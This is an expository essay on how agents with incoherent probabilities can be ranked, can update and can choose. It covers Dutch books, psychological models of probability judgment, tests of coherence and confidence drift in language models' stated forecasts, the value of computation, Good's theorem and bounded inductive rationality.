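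Staffel considers two ways to rank belief states when evidence matters as well as coherence. According to Jackson, the "bundle" strategy is to measure a belief state's distance from the nearest state that satisfies all the norms, while the "piecemeal" strategy is to measure its distance from each norm separately and then combine the results. Staffel thinks the bundle strategy has significant advantages.

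It works well for Joshua. The only coherent state that fits the known chances is 20% for heads and 80% for tails. His present credences are at a Manhattan distance of 0.6 from it, because his credence in tails is 60 points too low. Credences of 50% and 50% are also at a distance of 0.6, because each is off by 30 points. By this measure, Joshua gains nothing by moving to 50% and 50%, the nearest coherent state. Under the piecemeal strategy, the same move would improve his coherence but worsen his fit with the evidence, and we would then need a way to weigh one against the other.

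Bundling is harder when the agent doesn't know what its evidence supports. Suppose two logic students see an unfamiliar formula that is a logical truth. One hasn't worked it out and gives it 50% credence, while the other guesses and gives it 100%. The guesser is closer to coherence, but most people would call the cautious student more reasonable. Staffel distinguishes which credence is rational to have from whether a student holds it rationally. The guesser has the right credence for a bad reason. Jackson replies that this assumes everyone's evidence fully supports every logical truth, including those they could never work out.

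The example also shows that the theorem is of limited use to an agent that is uncertain about logic. The only coherent credence in the formula is 100%, so becoming coherent means reaching the right answer. The student who gives it 50% can't do that without first finding a proof. The students therefore can't use their distance from coherence to choose their credences, though someone who already knows the answer can use it to grade them.

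An agent may also have good reasons to tolerate a little incoherence. Staffel argues that people often treat a very likely claim as true because this makes reasoning easier. Suppose someone is 98% confident that a shop is open and plans their afternoon as if it were certain, without changing their 2% credence that it is closed. Their working credences now add up to 102%, so they would pay $1.02 for a pair of bets, one on open and one on closed, that together return exactly $1. They could avoid this loss by recalculating their other credences as if the shop were certain to be open, but the effort would defeat the purpose of the shortcut.

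### What happens when incoherent agents learn?

Boris Babic objects that comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck, because of what can happen when those agents update. He considers agents who update by conditionalization without rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose Ann and Bob have credences about rain and about whether there will be a storm warning. Both are slightly incoherent, but in different places.

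| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and rain | 6% | 5% |
| Warning and no rain | 6% | 5% |
| Warning | 10% | 10% |
| No warning and rain | 45% | 47% |
| No warning and no rain | 45% | 47% |
| No warning | 90% | 90% |
| **Distance from coherence now** | **0.02** | **0.04** |
| **After a warning** | **0.20** | **0** |
| **After no warning** | **0** | **0.04** |

Ann starts out closer to coherence than Bob, but which of them is more coherent tomorrow depends on whether the weather office issues a warning. If it does, Ann divides her 6% credence in "warning and rain" by her 10% credence in a warning, and does the same with her 6% credence in "warning and no rain". She ends up with 60% credence in rain and 60% in no rain, while Bob has a coherent 50% in each. If no warning comes, Ann is the coherent one.

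Ann's two-point error became a twenty-point error because conditionalization divides by the agent's earlier credence in what she learned, and Ann's was small. An error about an unlikely event hardly affects an agent's distance from coherence until the agent learns that the event happened. So present distance is a poor guide to later distance, at least for agents that conditionalize.

In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel conclude instead that incoherent agents should update in a different way. They count an agent's plans for updating as part of its belief state and measure how much those plans add to the largest sure loss. Under their rule, "tolerant conditionalization", the agent chooses plans that add as little as possible. For a coherent agent, this is ordinary conditionalization. Ann could plan to respond to a warning by moving to any coherent pair of credences in rain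 and no rain between 40/60 and 60/40, such as 50/50, because each pair fits some coherent state at a distance of 0.02 from her present one. Moving to 70/30 would also make her coherent about rain, but the plan would fit her present credences less well and increase her sure loss.

The same test applies when an agent forms a new opinion without new evidence. The earlier agent that kept the four rows of the rain table but put its credence in rain at 55%, not 50%, has a distance from coherence of 0.05. If it now needs a credence in no rain, choosing 50% would match the sum of its two rows without rain and leave the distance unchanged. Choosing 45% would make its credences in rain and no rain add up to 100%, but it would double the distance to 0.10. An agent can therefore reason sensibly from incoherent credences without repairing them first.

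This answers part of Babic's objection, since an agent with suitable plans need not become less coherent when it learns something. But De Bona and Staffel offer the rule as a way to evaluate updates, not as instructions an incoherent thinker could follow directly. To do so, Ann would have to notice that her credences about the warning don't add up, and an agent with thousands of credences may not find the error before the warning comes.

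### The ideal as a measuring point

On Zynda's view, the ideal of coherence gives agents a reason to improve their methods, and to get closer to coherence as those methods improve, even if nobody ever reaches it. Similarly, a machinist measures a part against a perfect cylinder, although no metal part is ever perfectly cylindrical.

The nearest coherent state need not be a prior in any of the three senses given at the start. The agent need not have stored it or derive later credences from it. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.6 in X and 0.6 in not-X on Monday, and 0.9 and 0.2 on Tuesday. By squared distance, the nearest coherent state is 0.5 and 0.5 on Monday, and 0.85 and 0.15 on Tuesday. An observer can tell from these credences that the agent was closer to coherence on Tuesday, but not whether it had a good reason to become more confident of X.

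Coherence can therefore serve as a standard for each belief state in a series even if the states don't come from a single prior. This preserves a modest part of the norm claim: other things being equal, an agent does better to have more coherent credences at any one time. It doesn't follow that the agent ought to reason as if from one prior throughout its life.

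## What do tests on people and language models show?

How close real belief states come to coherence is a question for experiments. Four tests are useful:

- **Complements:** do the agent's credences in X and not-X add up to 100%?
- **Repetition:** does the agent give the same answer when somebody repeats the question?
- **Order:** does the same evidence lead to the same credence in any order?
- **Drift:** can an observer predict which way the agent's credence will move? If so, the agent may be violating the martingale property.

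An agent that updates one prior and reports its credences accurately should pass the first three tests, and usually the fourth. Psychologists and economists have proposed three models of how people depart from this ideal. In the first, people have a coherent distribution but make random errors in reading it. In the second, people imagine a few examples and count them, without calculating with probabilities. In the third, people have only a few belief states available and jump between them.

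| | Complements | Repetition | Order | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prior, accurate reports | 100% | Same answer | No effect | None expected |
| Coherent distribution, noisy reading | 100% on average | Answers vary | No prediction | No prediction |
| Counting imagined examples | 100% on average | Answers vary | Can matter | No prediction |
| A few available belief states | 100% | Same answer | Can matter | Possible |

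The view that agents have only a series of partly coherent belief states allows all of these failures but requires none, so it makes no definite prediction. A failed test can therefore be evidence that an agent lacks a prior without showing much about what the agent has instead.

### Noisy reading

People often judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The usual explanation is that people rely on rules of thumb that ignore the laws of probability. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow those laws but make random errors. In their model, someone estimates the probability of rain by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones. Each time, there is a small chance d of mistaking a dry day for a rainy one, or the reverse. If P is the true share of rainy days in memory, then:

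average estimate = (1 − 2d) × P + d

Misreading pulls estimates towards 50%, because a rare event has few occurrences to miss and many non-occurrences to count by mistake. Suppose someone's memories match the rain table exactly and d is 10%:

| Event | Share in memory | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 50% | 50% |
| Barometer fell | 50% | 50% |
| Rain and barometer fell | 30% | 34% |
| Rain or barometer fell, or both | 70% | 66% |
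| Rain, barometer steady | 20% | 26% |
| No rain, barometer fell | 20% | 26% |
| No rain, barometer steady | 30% | 34% |

The probabilities of an event and its negation still add up to 100% on average, but the four rows of the original rain table now add up to 120%. Experiments have found the same pattern in people. Their estimates for two complementary events add up to 100% on average, but their estimates for several mutually exclusive events typically add up to more than their estimate that one of them will happen.

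The model also predicts that the errors cancel in the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which the laws of probability require to be zero. In the table, the sum is 50 + 50 − 34 − 66 = 0. Costello and Watts calculated this sum for 83 people who had estimated how often 12 pairs of weather conditions, such as "cloudy" and "cold", occur in Ireland. The average was 0.66 on a 100-point scale, although 49% of the answers about "A and B" showed the conjunction fallacy.

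This result is striking, but it is an average. The standard deviation was 27 points, so the sum for one person and one pair of conditions was often far from zero. According to Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, whose own model is described next, later work found that the sum also deviates predictably from zero for particular pairs. Costello and Watts have since allowed for more noise in questions containing "and" or "or". Their original model doesn't cover updating, so even if it is right, it implies only that people have a coherent belief state at one time, not that they have a prior that determines their later credences.

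### Counting imagined examples

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that the mind recalls or imagines a few cases and counts how often the event happens. Someone might imagine eight afternoons, with rain on three of them. The raw frequency is 3/8, but raw frequencies from small samples are too extreme. A single imagined afternoon could only give 0% or 100%. The mind therefore adds a small number β to both the rainy and the dry count. With β = 1, the estimate becomes:

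(3 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 40%

This correction improves accuracy if β suits the probabilities the person usually encounters, but it makes the estimates incoherent on average. An event with a true probability of 30% occurs in an average of 2.4 of eight imagined cases, so the average estimate is 3.4/10, or 34%. The noise model gave the same figure. For simple events and for combinations with "and" or "or", the two models predict the same averages whenever d = β / (N + 2β), where N is the number of imagined cases. The Irish weather data therefore can't show whether people misread their memories or correct for small samples.

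The models predict different estimates of conditional probabilities. Suppose ice and frost each occur on 10% of days, and both occur on 8%, so the true probability of ice given frost is 80%. In the noise model, a person divides the number of days they read as having both by the number they read as having frost. Many of the days they read as frosty had no frost, so the average estimate falls to about 43%. In the sampling model, a person imagines only frosty days, so the average estimate is 74%. Zhu and colleagues tested such cases in two experiments, the first of which asked 59 people about pairs such as "icy" and "frosty". The sampling model predicted the average answers better. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on how many cases the researchers assumed people imagine.

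An agent that judges probabilities by sampling may still have a coherent distribution of a kind. Zhu and colleagues assume an internal model that generates cases in proportion to their probability, though nothing in the mind stores or calculates those probabilities. If that is right, the incoherence arises when the mind estimates a probability from a few cases.

But what comes to mind also depends on the question. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "-ing", and how many have "n" as their sixth letter. People gave a higher estimate for "-ing", although every such word also has "n" as its sixth letter. According to *The samplr package*, people's probability judgments are also lower when the question mentions unlikely examples than when it mentions likely ones. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) attributes several such effects to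 small samples of imagined cases, which depend on where the sampling starts. Only a long run of cases would remove the influence of the starting point. If each question has a different starting point, the answers come from different partial samples, and it is less clear that one distribution explains them.

The sampling model also bears on whether more coherent people are more accurate. Earlier studies generally found no relationship, but *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022) found a positive one. It uses the sampling model to show that the earlier studies could have missed a real relationship.

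### Noise, incoherence or a different prior?

Suppose Ann says that rain and no rain are each 60% likely. She may be accurately reporting an incoherent belief state, or noisily reporting beliefs of 50% and 50%. Repeating the questions helps if her errors are random, since her answers should then average 50% each. If she says 60% every time, random noise isn't the explanation, but a habit of adding ten points to coherent beliefs would produce the same answers as incoherence. The noise model makes incoherence even harder to identify, because the four rows that add up to 120% come from coherent memories, and averaging repeated answers wouldn't bring the total down to 100%.

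Researchers can also mistake an unexpected prior for an error. In *Prior Divergence*, Fang, Carp and Shapira (2011) gave 79 students a well-known puzzle about bidding for a company. The company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, who knows the exact value, and 50% more to the bidder. If every value is equally likely, a company whose owner accepts $60 a share is worth $30 on average to the owner and $45 to the bidder. Every positive bid loses money on average for the same reason, so it is best not to bid. The students bid $57 on average.

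Fang and colleagues also asked the students for their own probabilities. Only 47% of those who had read that all values were equally likely gave equal probabilities, compared with 36% of those who hadn't. The students overbid by about $4 on average, judged by each student's own probabilities.

That last figure makes the students look more rational than they were. It compares each bid with what the company would be worth on average if the owner accepted that bid, rather than with the best bid. By this measure, a student who thinks all values equally likely and bids $60 overbids by only $15, although the best bid is zero. The experiment shows that many students didn't adopt the prior they were given, but it doesn't show that they reasoned well from their own.

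### Jumping among a few belief states

*Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2025) describes agents who can hold only some of the possible belief states. Such an agent divides all possible belief states into regions and has one representative state for each. After receiving evidence, it finds the region containing the belief state that Bayes' rule would give and adopts that region's representative state.

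Suppose an agent's credence in rain can only be 20%, 50% or 80%. It adopts 20% if Bayes' rule gives less than 35%, 80% if Bayes' rule gives more than 65%, and 50% otherwise. It starts at 50% and learns that the barometer fell. Bayes' rule gives 60%, so the agent stays at 50%. If it then received nine more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, one at a time, it would still be at 50%, whereas a Bayesian would reach 98%.

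The order of evidence can matter too. Suppose one forecaster's report is twice as likely if it will rain, and another's is twice as likely if it won't. A Bayesian who starts with 50% credence in rain returns to 50% after hearing both reports, whichever comes first.

| | After first report | After second report |
|---|---|---|
| Report for rain comes first | 80% | 80% |
| Report against rain comes first | 20% | 20% |

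In the first row, Bayes' rule takes the agent from 50% to 66.7%, so it jumps to 80%. The second report would lower the 80% to 66.7%, which is still in the top region. An agent that remembered both reports and judged them together would stay at 50%, so the effect occurs because the agent forgets the evidence and keeps only the representative state.

This agent's credence can also drift predictably. Suppose a forecast has a one-third chance of raising a Bayesian's credence in rain from 50% to 70%, and a two-thirds chance of lowering it to 40%. The coarse agent will move to 80% in the first case and stay at 50% in the second, so its expected future credence is 60%. The forecast may also make its decisions worse. If cancelling a picnic is worthwhile only when rain is more than 75% likely, the agent will wrongly cancel whenever it moves to 80%. Without the forecast, it would have kept the picnic,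 which is the right choice in both cases.

Jakobsen proves that an agent updates in this way if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Only the likelihood ratios of the evidence matter.
- If either of two messages would lead the agent to the same belief state, then so does learning only that one of them arrived.
- If Bayes' rule would lead exactly to one of the available belief states, the agent adopts that state.

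Researchers could test these conditions. They are also close to full Bayesianism, because under mild assumptions, adding the converse of any one of them makes the agent a Bayesian. The converse of the first, for instance, is that the agent never responds in the same way to evidence with different likelihood ratios.

Jakobsen argues that the coarse Bayesian model can fit many experimental findings, including people who react too weakly to some evidence and too strongly to other evidence. The theorem doesn't show that people are coarse Bayesians, though, and the model is flexible partly because each person may have different regions. The model leaves out conjunction fallacies, since every available belief state is coherent.

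A finite agent nonetheless has a good reason to work this way. Jakobsen describes a 2014 result by Andrea Wilson about an agent that must choose between two options with only a fixed number of memory states. Its best strategy assigns each memory state a region of beliefs and a representative belief. This agent starts from a prior, but once it has forgotten its evidence, its next credence depends on which memory state it is in rather than on what the prior would imply given everything it has learned.

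### Language models' stated probabilities

Language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A tester can ask a model the same question thousands of times in separate sessions, so that it has no record of its earlier answers. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported that language models' stated probabilities are incoherent. In 2025, Daniel Paleka and colleagues checked selected relations between models' forecasts, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.

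*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) checks all the relations in a set of forecasts at once by calculating the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee with $1 in total stakes. This profit also measures how far the forecasts are from coherence. A profit of 1 cent means that some coherent distribution is within one percentage point of every stated probability, and none is closer.

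In one example, a model gave 40.00% to a share's return falling in one range and 38.33% to the range next to it, but 81.67% to the two ranges together. The first two figures add to only 78.33%. A bookmaker could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents by spreading $1 over bets on all three.

In their main test, Andrews and Sarkar gave fifteen models the previous 60 daily returns of a share and divided the next day's possible return into four ranges. Each model stated a probability for each of the 14 combinations of these ranges that were neither impossible nor certain, using a separate session for each. They repeated this for 100 pairs of a share and a date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents.

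The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average squared errors were all between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Further tests on GPT-OSS-120B help to locate the source of its incoherence:

- **Repetition:** 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs, so averaging them helped only a little.
- **Asking together:** when one request contained all 14 questions, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level of rounding error.
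- **Irrelevant remarks:** most of the added notes made its answers less coherent, including one about having had coffee that morning. Two of the largest increases came from an uninformed guess of "around 70%" and a remark about feeling optimistic.
- **Instructions:** telling it to count past returns in each range and adjust from there made its answers less coherent, while supplying the counts made them more coherent.

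Random errors in reading a coherent distribution don't explain these results well, because the errors mostly stay the same. The pattern looks more like fragmentation, with the model using different information for different questions. The joint answers may be nearly coherent simply because, when related questions appear side by side, a model can do the arithmetic to make its answers agree, even if it had no coherent opinion beforehand. These further tests used only one model and one kind of forecast, so other models may behave differently.

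### Drift in language models

Fabian Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violate the martingale property in simple artificial tasks. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for violations while models reasoned about more realistic questions. It tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting, disputed opinions from the online forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how confident they were at each stage.

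The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in confidence from the initial confidence. With a score of 0.1, a model that starts ten points more confident gains one point more, or loses one point less, at each step of reasoning. A positive score means that opinions tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

| Task | Average score for step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 |
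| Accepting papers | 0.086 |
| Disputed opinions | 0.103 |

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions that used step-by-step reasoning. Instructions to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072. In forecasting, larger scores were associated with less accurate predictions.

Random mistakes by the judge can't easily explain the positive scores. If the judge happened to rate a model's initial confidence too high, the later rating would tend to be lower, which would push the score down. But a systematic change in tone could explain the positive scores. If a model starts with cautious language and ends with a firm conclusion, the judge may record growing confidence when only the style changed.

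A positive score also doesn't by itself show that a model is incoherent. The martingale property concerns how an agent expects its credences to change, judged by those same credences, whereas He and colleagues measure how models' credences actually change on average. A coherent but underconfident agent might give 60% to claims that turn out to be true 90% of the time. As it learned more, its credences would tend to rise, and an observer who knew its track record could predict this even though the agent couldn't. The positive scores show that the models' expressed confidence changes predictably, but poor initial judgments may cause this as well as bad updating.

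In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) read a model's probabilities directly instead of using a judge. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers visible. The martingale property requires the average probability of choosing each option to stay the same from one answer to the next. In an example with Llama, the average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average doesn't prove that the property holds.

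They reduced the drift by first showing the model five answers it had given to the question in separate sessions. Training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones reduced the drift further. But a model's probabilities don't necessarily approach its real opinion as they settle. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama's direct answers were right 78% of the time. The answers it favoured across a long sequence were right only 50% of the time without the five initial answers, and 78% with them.

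One possible reason is that the instructions included a sample sequence of varied answers to show the format. Kim and colleagues report that the models used the sample only for the layout. Still, a model asked for a sequence may produce answers that make a plausible sequence, and in that case the probability that "C" comes next is not a credence that C is correct.

The studies of language models measure three different things: the number a model states, the confidence a judge reads into its text, and the probability of its next answer. Andrews and Sarkar note that a model's responses may not match its "true" beliefs, if it has any. A model might state a probability of 60% that a program works and then act as if it were certain. To find out which of these numbers guides a model's choices, researchers would have to compare all three with what the model does when something depends on the answer.

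## How should an agent with incoherent beliefs choose?

An agent whose credences conflict may choose differently depending on which of them it uses. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 in X and also 0.6 in not-X. It cares only about money, and it can have either $5.50 for certain or a bet that pays $10 if X is true. To maximize expected utility, it should take whichever is worth more, but it can work out the value of the bet in two ways:

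| Description of the bet | Value of the bet | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| $10 if X, otherwise nothing | 0.6 × $10 = $6 | The bet |
| $10 for certain, minus $10 if not-X | $10 − 0.6 × $10 = $4 | The sure $5.50 |

Both lines describe the same bet. A coherent agent gets the same value from each, because its credences in X and not-X add up to 1. This agent will take the bet or the money depending on which description it uses.

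It doesn't help to apply the usual formula to every option, multiplying each outcome's value by its credence and adding up the results. The bet is then worth $6, but the $5.50, which the agent gets whether or not X is true, is worth 0.6 × $5.50 + 0.6 × $5.50 = $6.60. The agent would choose the $5.50 over the bet, but it would also be willing to pay up to $6.60 for that $5.50.

The agent has to resolve the conflict only when the sure sum is between $4 and $6. If the sum were $3, the bet would be worth more on either valuation, and if it were $7, the money would be worth more on both.

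### Repairs and rules of thumb

The agent could make its credences coherent just before acting. The nearest coherent state by straight-line distance is 0.5 in X and 0.5 in not-X. The bet is then worth $5, so the agent should take the $5.50. This method is quick and always gives an answer, but the nearest coherent state may fit the evidence badly, as in the example of Joshua's coin.

Separate repairs may also be incoherent when combined. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and the agent's credences in their winning add up to 120%. Before each bet on a candidate, the agent repairs only its credences that this candidate will win and that someone else will. Each pair then adds up to 100%, but the agent's credences in the three candidates' winning may still add up to more than 100%.

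| Candidate | Credence in winning | Credence in someone else winning | Credence in winning after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Bob | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Carol | 30% | 90% | 20% |
| **Total** | **120%** | | **90%** |

Each repair makes one pair of credences add up to 100%, but the three repaired credences add up to only 90%. Repairing all three together would give about 43%, 33% and 23%. But the agent would first have to find every credence that bears on the election, and a bounded agent can't search all its beliefs before every choice.

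Another remedy is to follow a rule that doesn't use credences. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* gives an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. A player can catch a ball by moving so that the angle to it stays within a certain range, without calculating where it will land. The chapter points out that expected utility theory specifies which act an agent should choose, not how the agent should find it. Habits, plans and rules of thumb can therefore be good ways of maximizing expected utility.

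For the bet on X, the agent might follow the rule "take the sure money unless the bet could pay at least twice as much". Since $10 is less than twice $5.50, it takes the money. But it would do the same if it were 99% confident of X, so a rule like this works well only for the kinds of bets the agent usually meets. Herbert Simon studied a more flexible rule, satisficing, in which an agent searches until it finds a solution that reaches a preset level. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, work on satisficing has helped describe how real agents behave but hasn't produced a general theory of how they should choose. Such a theory would have to explain, for instance, how to set that level.

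### How long to think

The agent could also think harder about X. Suppose it has provisionally moved to 0.5 and expects that an hour's thought would take it to either 0.6 or 0.4, with equal probability. The value of that hour depends on the sure sum:

| Sure sum | Choice without thinking | Choice at 0.6 | Choice at 0.4 | Value of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | Either | Bet, worth $6 | Sure sum | $0.50 |
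| $5.50 | Sure sum | Bet, worth $6 | Sure sum | $0.25 |
| $6.50 | Sure sum | Sure sum | Sure sum | $0 |

With $5.50 on offer, an hour of thinking has a one-half chance of making the agent switch to a bet worth 50 cents more, so it should think only if the hour costs it less than 25 cents. If every sum were a thousand times larger, the hour would be worth $250. With $6.50 on offer, thinking is worthless because it can't change the choice.

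Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. They treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's final choice, minus what the agent loses by taking the time to compute. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu 1999), a summary of one chapter, lists two situations in which an agent shouldn't compute: when it would lose more from the delay than it would gain from the result, and when the result can't affect its choice.

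But working out the value of an hour's thought also takes time. The agent could first work out whether that calculation is worthwhile, but this would be another calculation to justify, and so on. If the agent had to justify every calculation with another one, it would never act.

Work on the value of computation limits this regress by using estimates that take little computation. A common simplification is to consider only the next step of thought, as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. This can make the agent stop thinking too soon. Suppose each step moves the agent's credence by five percentage points, up or down with equal probability. One step can raise the value of the bet from $5 to $5.50 at most, which only equals the sure sum, so the step seems worthless. But two steps have a one-quarter chance of raising the value to $6, which is 50 cents more than the sure sum, so together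 they are worth 12.5 cents. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) study how an agent should divide its resources between solving a problem and deciding how to solve it.

At some level, the agent still has to follow a rule that it hasn't evaluated. This is not a serious objection if a choice can be good without being calculated. The rule only has to stop the agent's deliberation at roughly the right time.

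A harder problem is that the table makes sense only for an agent that is uncertain where its reasoning will lead, since a coherent agent has nothing to calculate. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), we shouldn't expect probabilities calculated with limited resources to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation too. Yet in many theories of bounded rationality, the agent is supposed to assign probabilities to the results of its unfinished calculations. Its estimate of the value of thinking may therefore be incoherent as well. A rough estimate can still be useful, but acting on it may not be best.

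### How dangerous is a Dutch book?

The same credences also expose the agent to a Dutch book, but in practice it can often avoid the loss. It may never meet anyone who offers it both bets. If it does, it may see that it would be paying too much for the two together, even if it doesn't know which credence is wrong. If it misses this, it may notice that it keeps losing to the same person and stop betting.

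A dealer who has to quote prices to everyone is more exposed than an agent who can decline bets, and an inconsistency spread over hundreds of related bets is hard to notice. An agent can also lose money in this way without a bookmaker. Suppose a farmer is 60% confident that the summer will be wet and 60% confident that it will be dry, and one or the other is bound to happen. The farmer pays $6,000 for drains that would save $10,000 in a wet summer, and $6,000 for irrigation that would save $10,000 in a dry one. The farmer has then spent $12,000 to save $10,000, whatever the weather.

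The harm from incoherent beliefs depends on which choices an agent faces as well as on how incoherent it is. Refusing every bet isn't a safe policy, because the agent would miss good bets. The Dutch book argument gives a bounded agent little reason to fear ruin, but it does give a reason to check credences that affect several large decisions at once.

### Is free evidence always worth having?

Before choosing, an agent can often gather evidence as well as think. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a coherent agent that is sure it will conditionalize and then choose the best option. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) points to another from 1931.

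The umbrella example shows how the proof works. The barometer is equally likely to fall or stay steady, and the agent's credence in rain will be 60% if it falls and 40% if it stays steady.

| Expected utility | Barometer fell | Barometer steady | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Take the umbrella | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Look first, then choose | 4.5 | 6 | 5.25 |

1. The value of each act now is the average of its values after each possible reading, weighted by the probability of that reading.
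2. If the agent looks first, it will choose the act with the highest value in the column for the reading it gets.
3. The bottom row is therefore at least as high as each of the other rows in every column, so its average is at least as high too.

Step 1 can fail for an incoherent agent. Suppose the agent has the conditional credences above but a credence in rain of only 30%. Leaving the umbrella now seems worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, while looking first is still worth 5.25. The agent would give up as much as 1.75 units of utility to avoid free evidence.

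Step 2 fails if the agent won't conditionalize. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms imagines that a villain is about to put a worm in your brain that makes you update on the opposite of whatever you observe. You would then leave your umbrella if you saw the barometer falling, which is worth 4, and take it if you saw the barometer holding steady, which is worth 4.5. Looking first is worth 4.25 on average, so you should choose without looking. An agent that updates correctly but then picks the worst option would have a similar reason not to look.

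The evidence must also leave the options as good as they were. Skyrms describes a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Schwarz's example, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, is a plot summary that spoils a crime novel. He also argues that the theorem can fail in less obvious ways, even for an agent that is sure to conditionalize and maximize expected utility. Suppose a psychologist puts $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would choose without information. If you trust her prediction and choose without information, you can expect to get the dollar. If you first read a note that is 90% likely to name the right box, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. This example assumes that you judge acts by their effects, as causal decision theory recommends.

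Other work relaxes Good's assumption about updating. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extends the result to agents that follow Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Skyrms extends it further, to an agent that thinks without observing anything. His main condition is a form of Reflection, which requires the agent to trust its later credences. Ulysses doesn't trust his, because he expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, and he is right to take precautions.

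If more free information were always available, an agent that always waited for it would never act. Skyrms therefore says that an agent should evaluate its whole strategy for deliberating, including the risk of never reaching a decision. His proof still assumes that the agent's credences are coherent before and after deliberation, so its guarantee doesn't extend to a semi-coherent agent.

### Full rationality for bounded agents

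The usual theory assumes that agents are consistent, logically omniscient, aware of every relevant possibility and opinionated about all of them. In *Imprecise Bayesianism*, Bradley (2017) tries to work out what full rationality, rather than a weaker kind, requires of agents that don't meet these assumptions. He rejects the conclusion that a bounded agent can only be more or less irrational.

*Bounded Rationality* gives an example of how a standard for ideal agents differs from one for bounded agents. Someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. An ideally coherent agent would answer "181 and 457" and collect the money. Staying silent is a mistake by the ideal standard, but it may not be one by the bounded standard, because you had no way to find the answer in time.

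Bradley's approach seems right for advice, since it is useless to tell people to do what they can't. But it needs an account of which limits count, or any error could be excused as the best the agent could do. Someone with an hour and a calculator has much less of an excuse. The value of computation gives part of that account, because it shows when further thought would have been worth the time and effort.

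### Learning to choose without a prior

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a standard of this kind. It applies to a long run of choices rather than to each choice separately, and it doesn't require the agent to have a prior or coherent credences. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also has a list of hypotheses, which in this theory are methods of choosing. Each hypothesis recommends an option in each round and forecasts the reward.

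The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- **Coverage:** if a method keeps forecasting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing the method by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the method only if the total reward in these tests falls further and further below the total forecast, without limit.

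Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure sum or bet on a distant binary digit of pi. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Standard decision theory can only tell the agent to calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. The two conditions give more useful advice:

1. One method always takes the sure sum and forecasts exactly that amount. Its forecasts are always right, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least as high as the sure sum.
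2. Another method always bets on the digit and forecasts 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the tests will average 0.5, which is more than the forecast. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and so on, so in the limit it must be at least 0.5.
3. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must actually earn the larger of the sure sum and 0.5 on average. It can do this only by taking the sure sum when it is above 0.5 and betting on the digit when it is below, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

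If the sure sum is 0.6, the agent learns to take it. It never needs a credence about any particular digit.

Average rewards can mislead, so the agent compares each method's rewards with that method's forecasts. A bad method may have a higher average than a good one if the agent tests the bad method mostly in rounds where every option is good and the good method mostly in rounds where every option is poor.

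Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each method bids the reward it forecasts but can't bid more than it has in its account. The agent follows the highest bidder, subtracts the bid from that method's account and adds the reward. A method that forecasts too high soon runs out of money. Every method also receives small allowances whose total grows without limit, so one that keeps outbidding the agent's estimate will eventually be tested again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the methods it tests.

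Their main guarantee applies when each round includes an option with a guaranteed minimum reward, and the agent's methods can quickly identify both the option and its minimum. In the long run, the agent's average reward will then be at least the average of those minimums. An agent that can always take a guaranteed sum instead of betting will therefore not keep falling for Dutch books, though it may lose to many of them first. A similar guarantee covers options whose rewards look random to an agent with limited computing power, as the digits of pi seem to.

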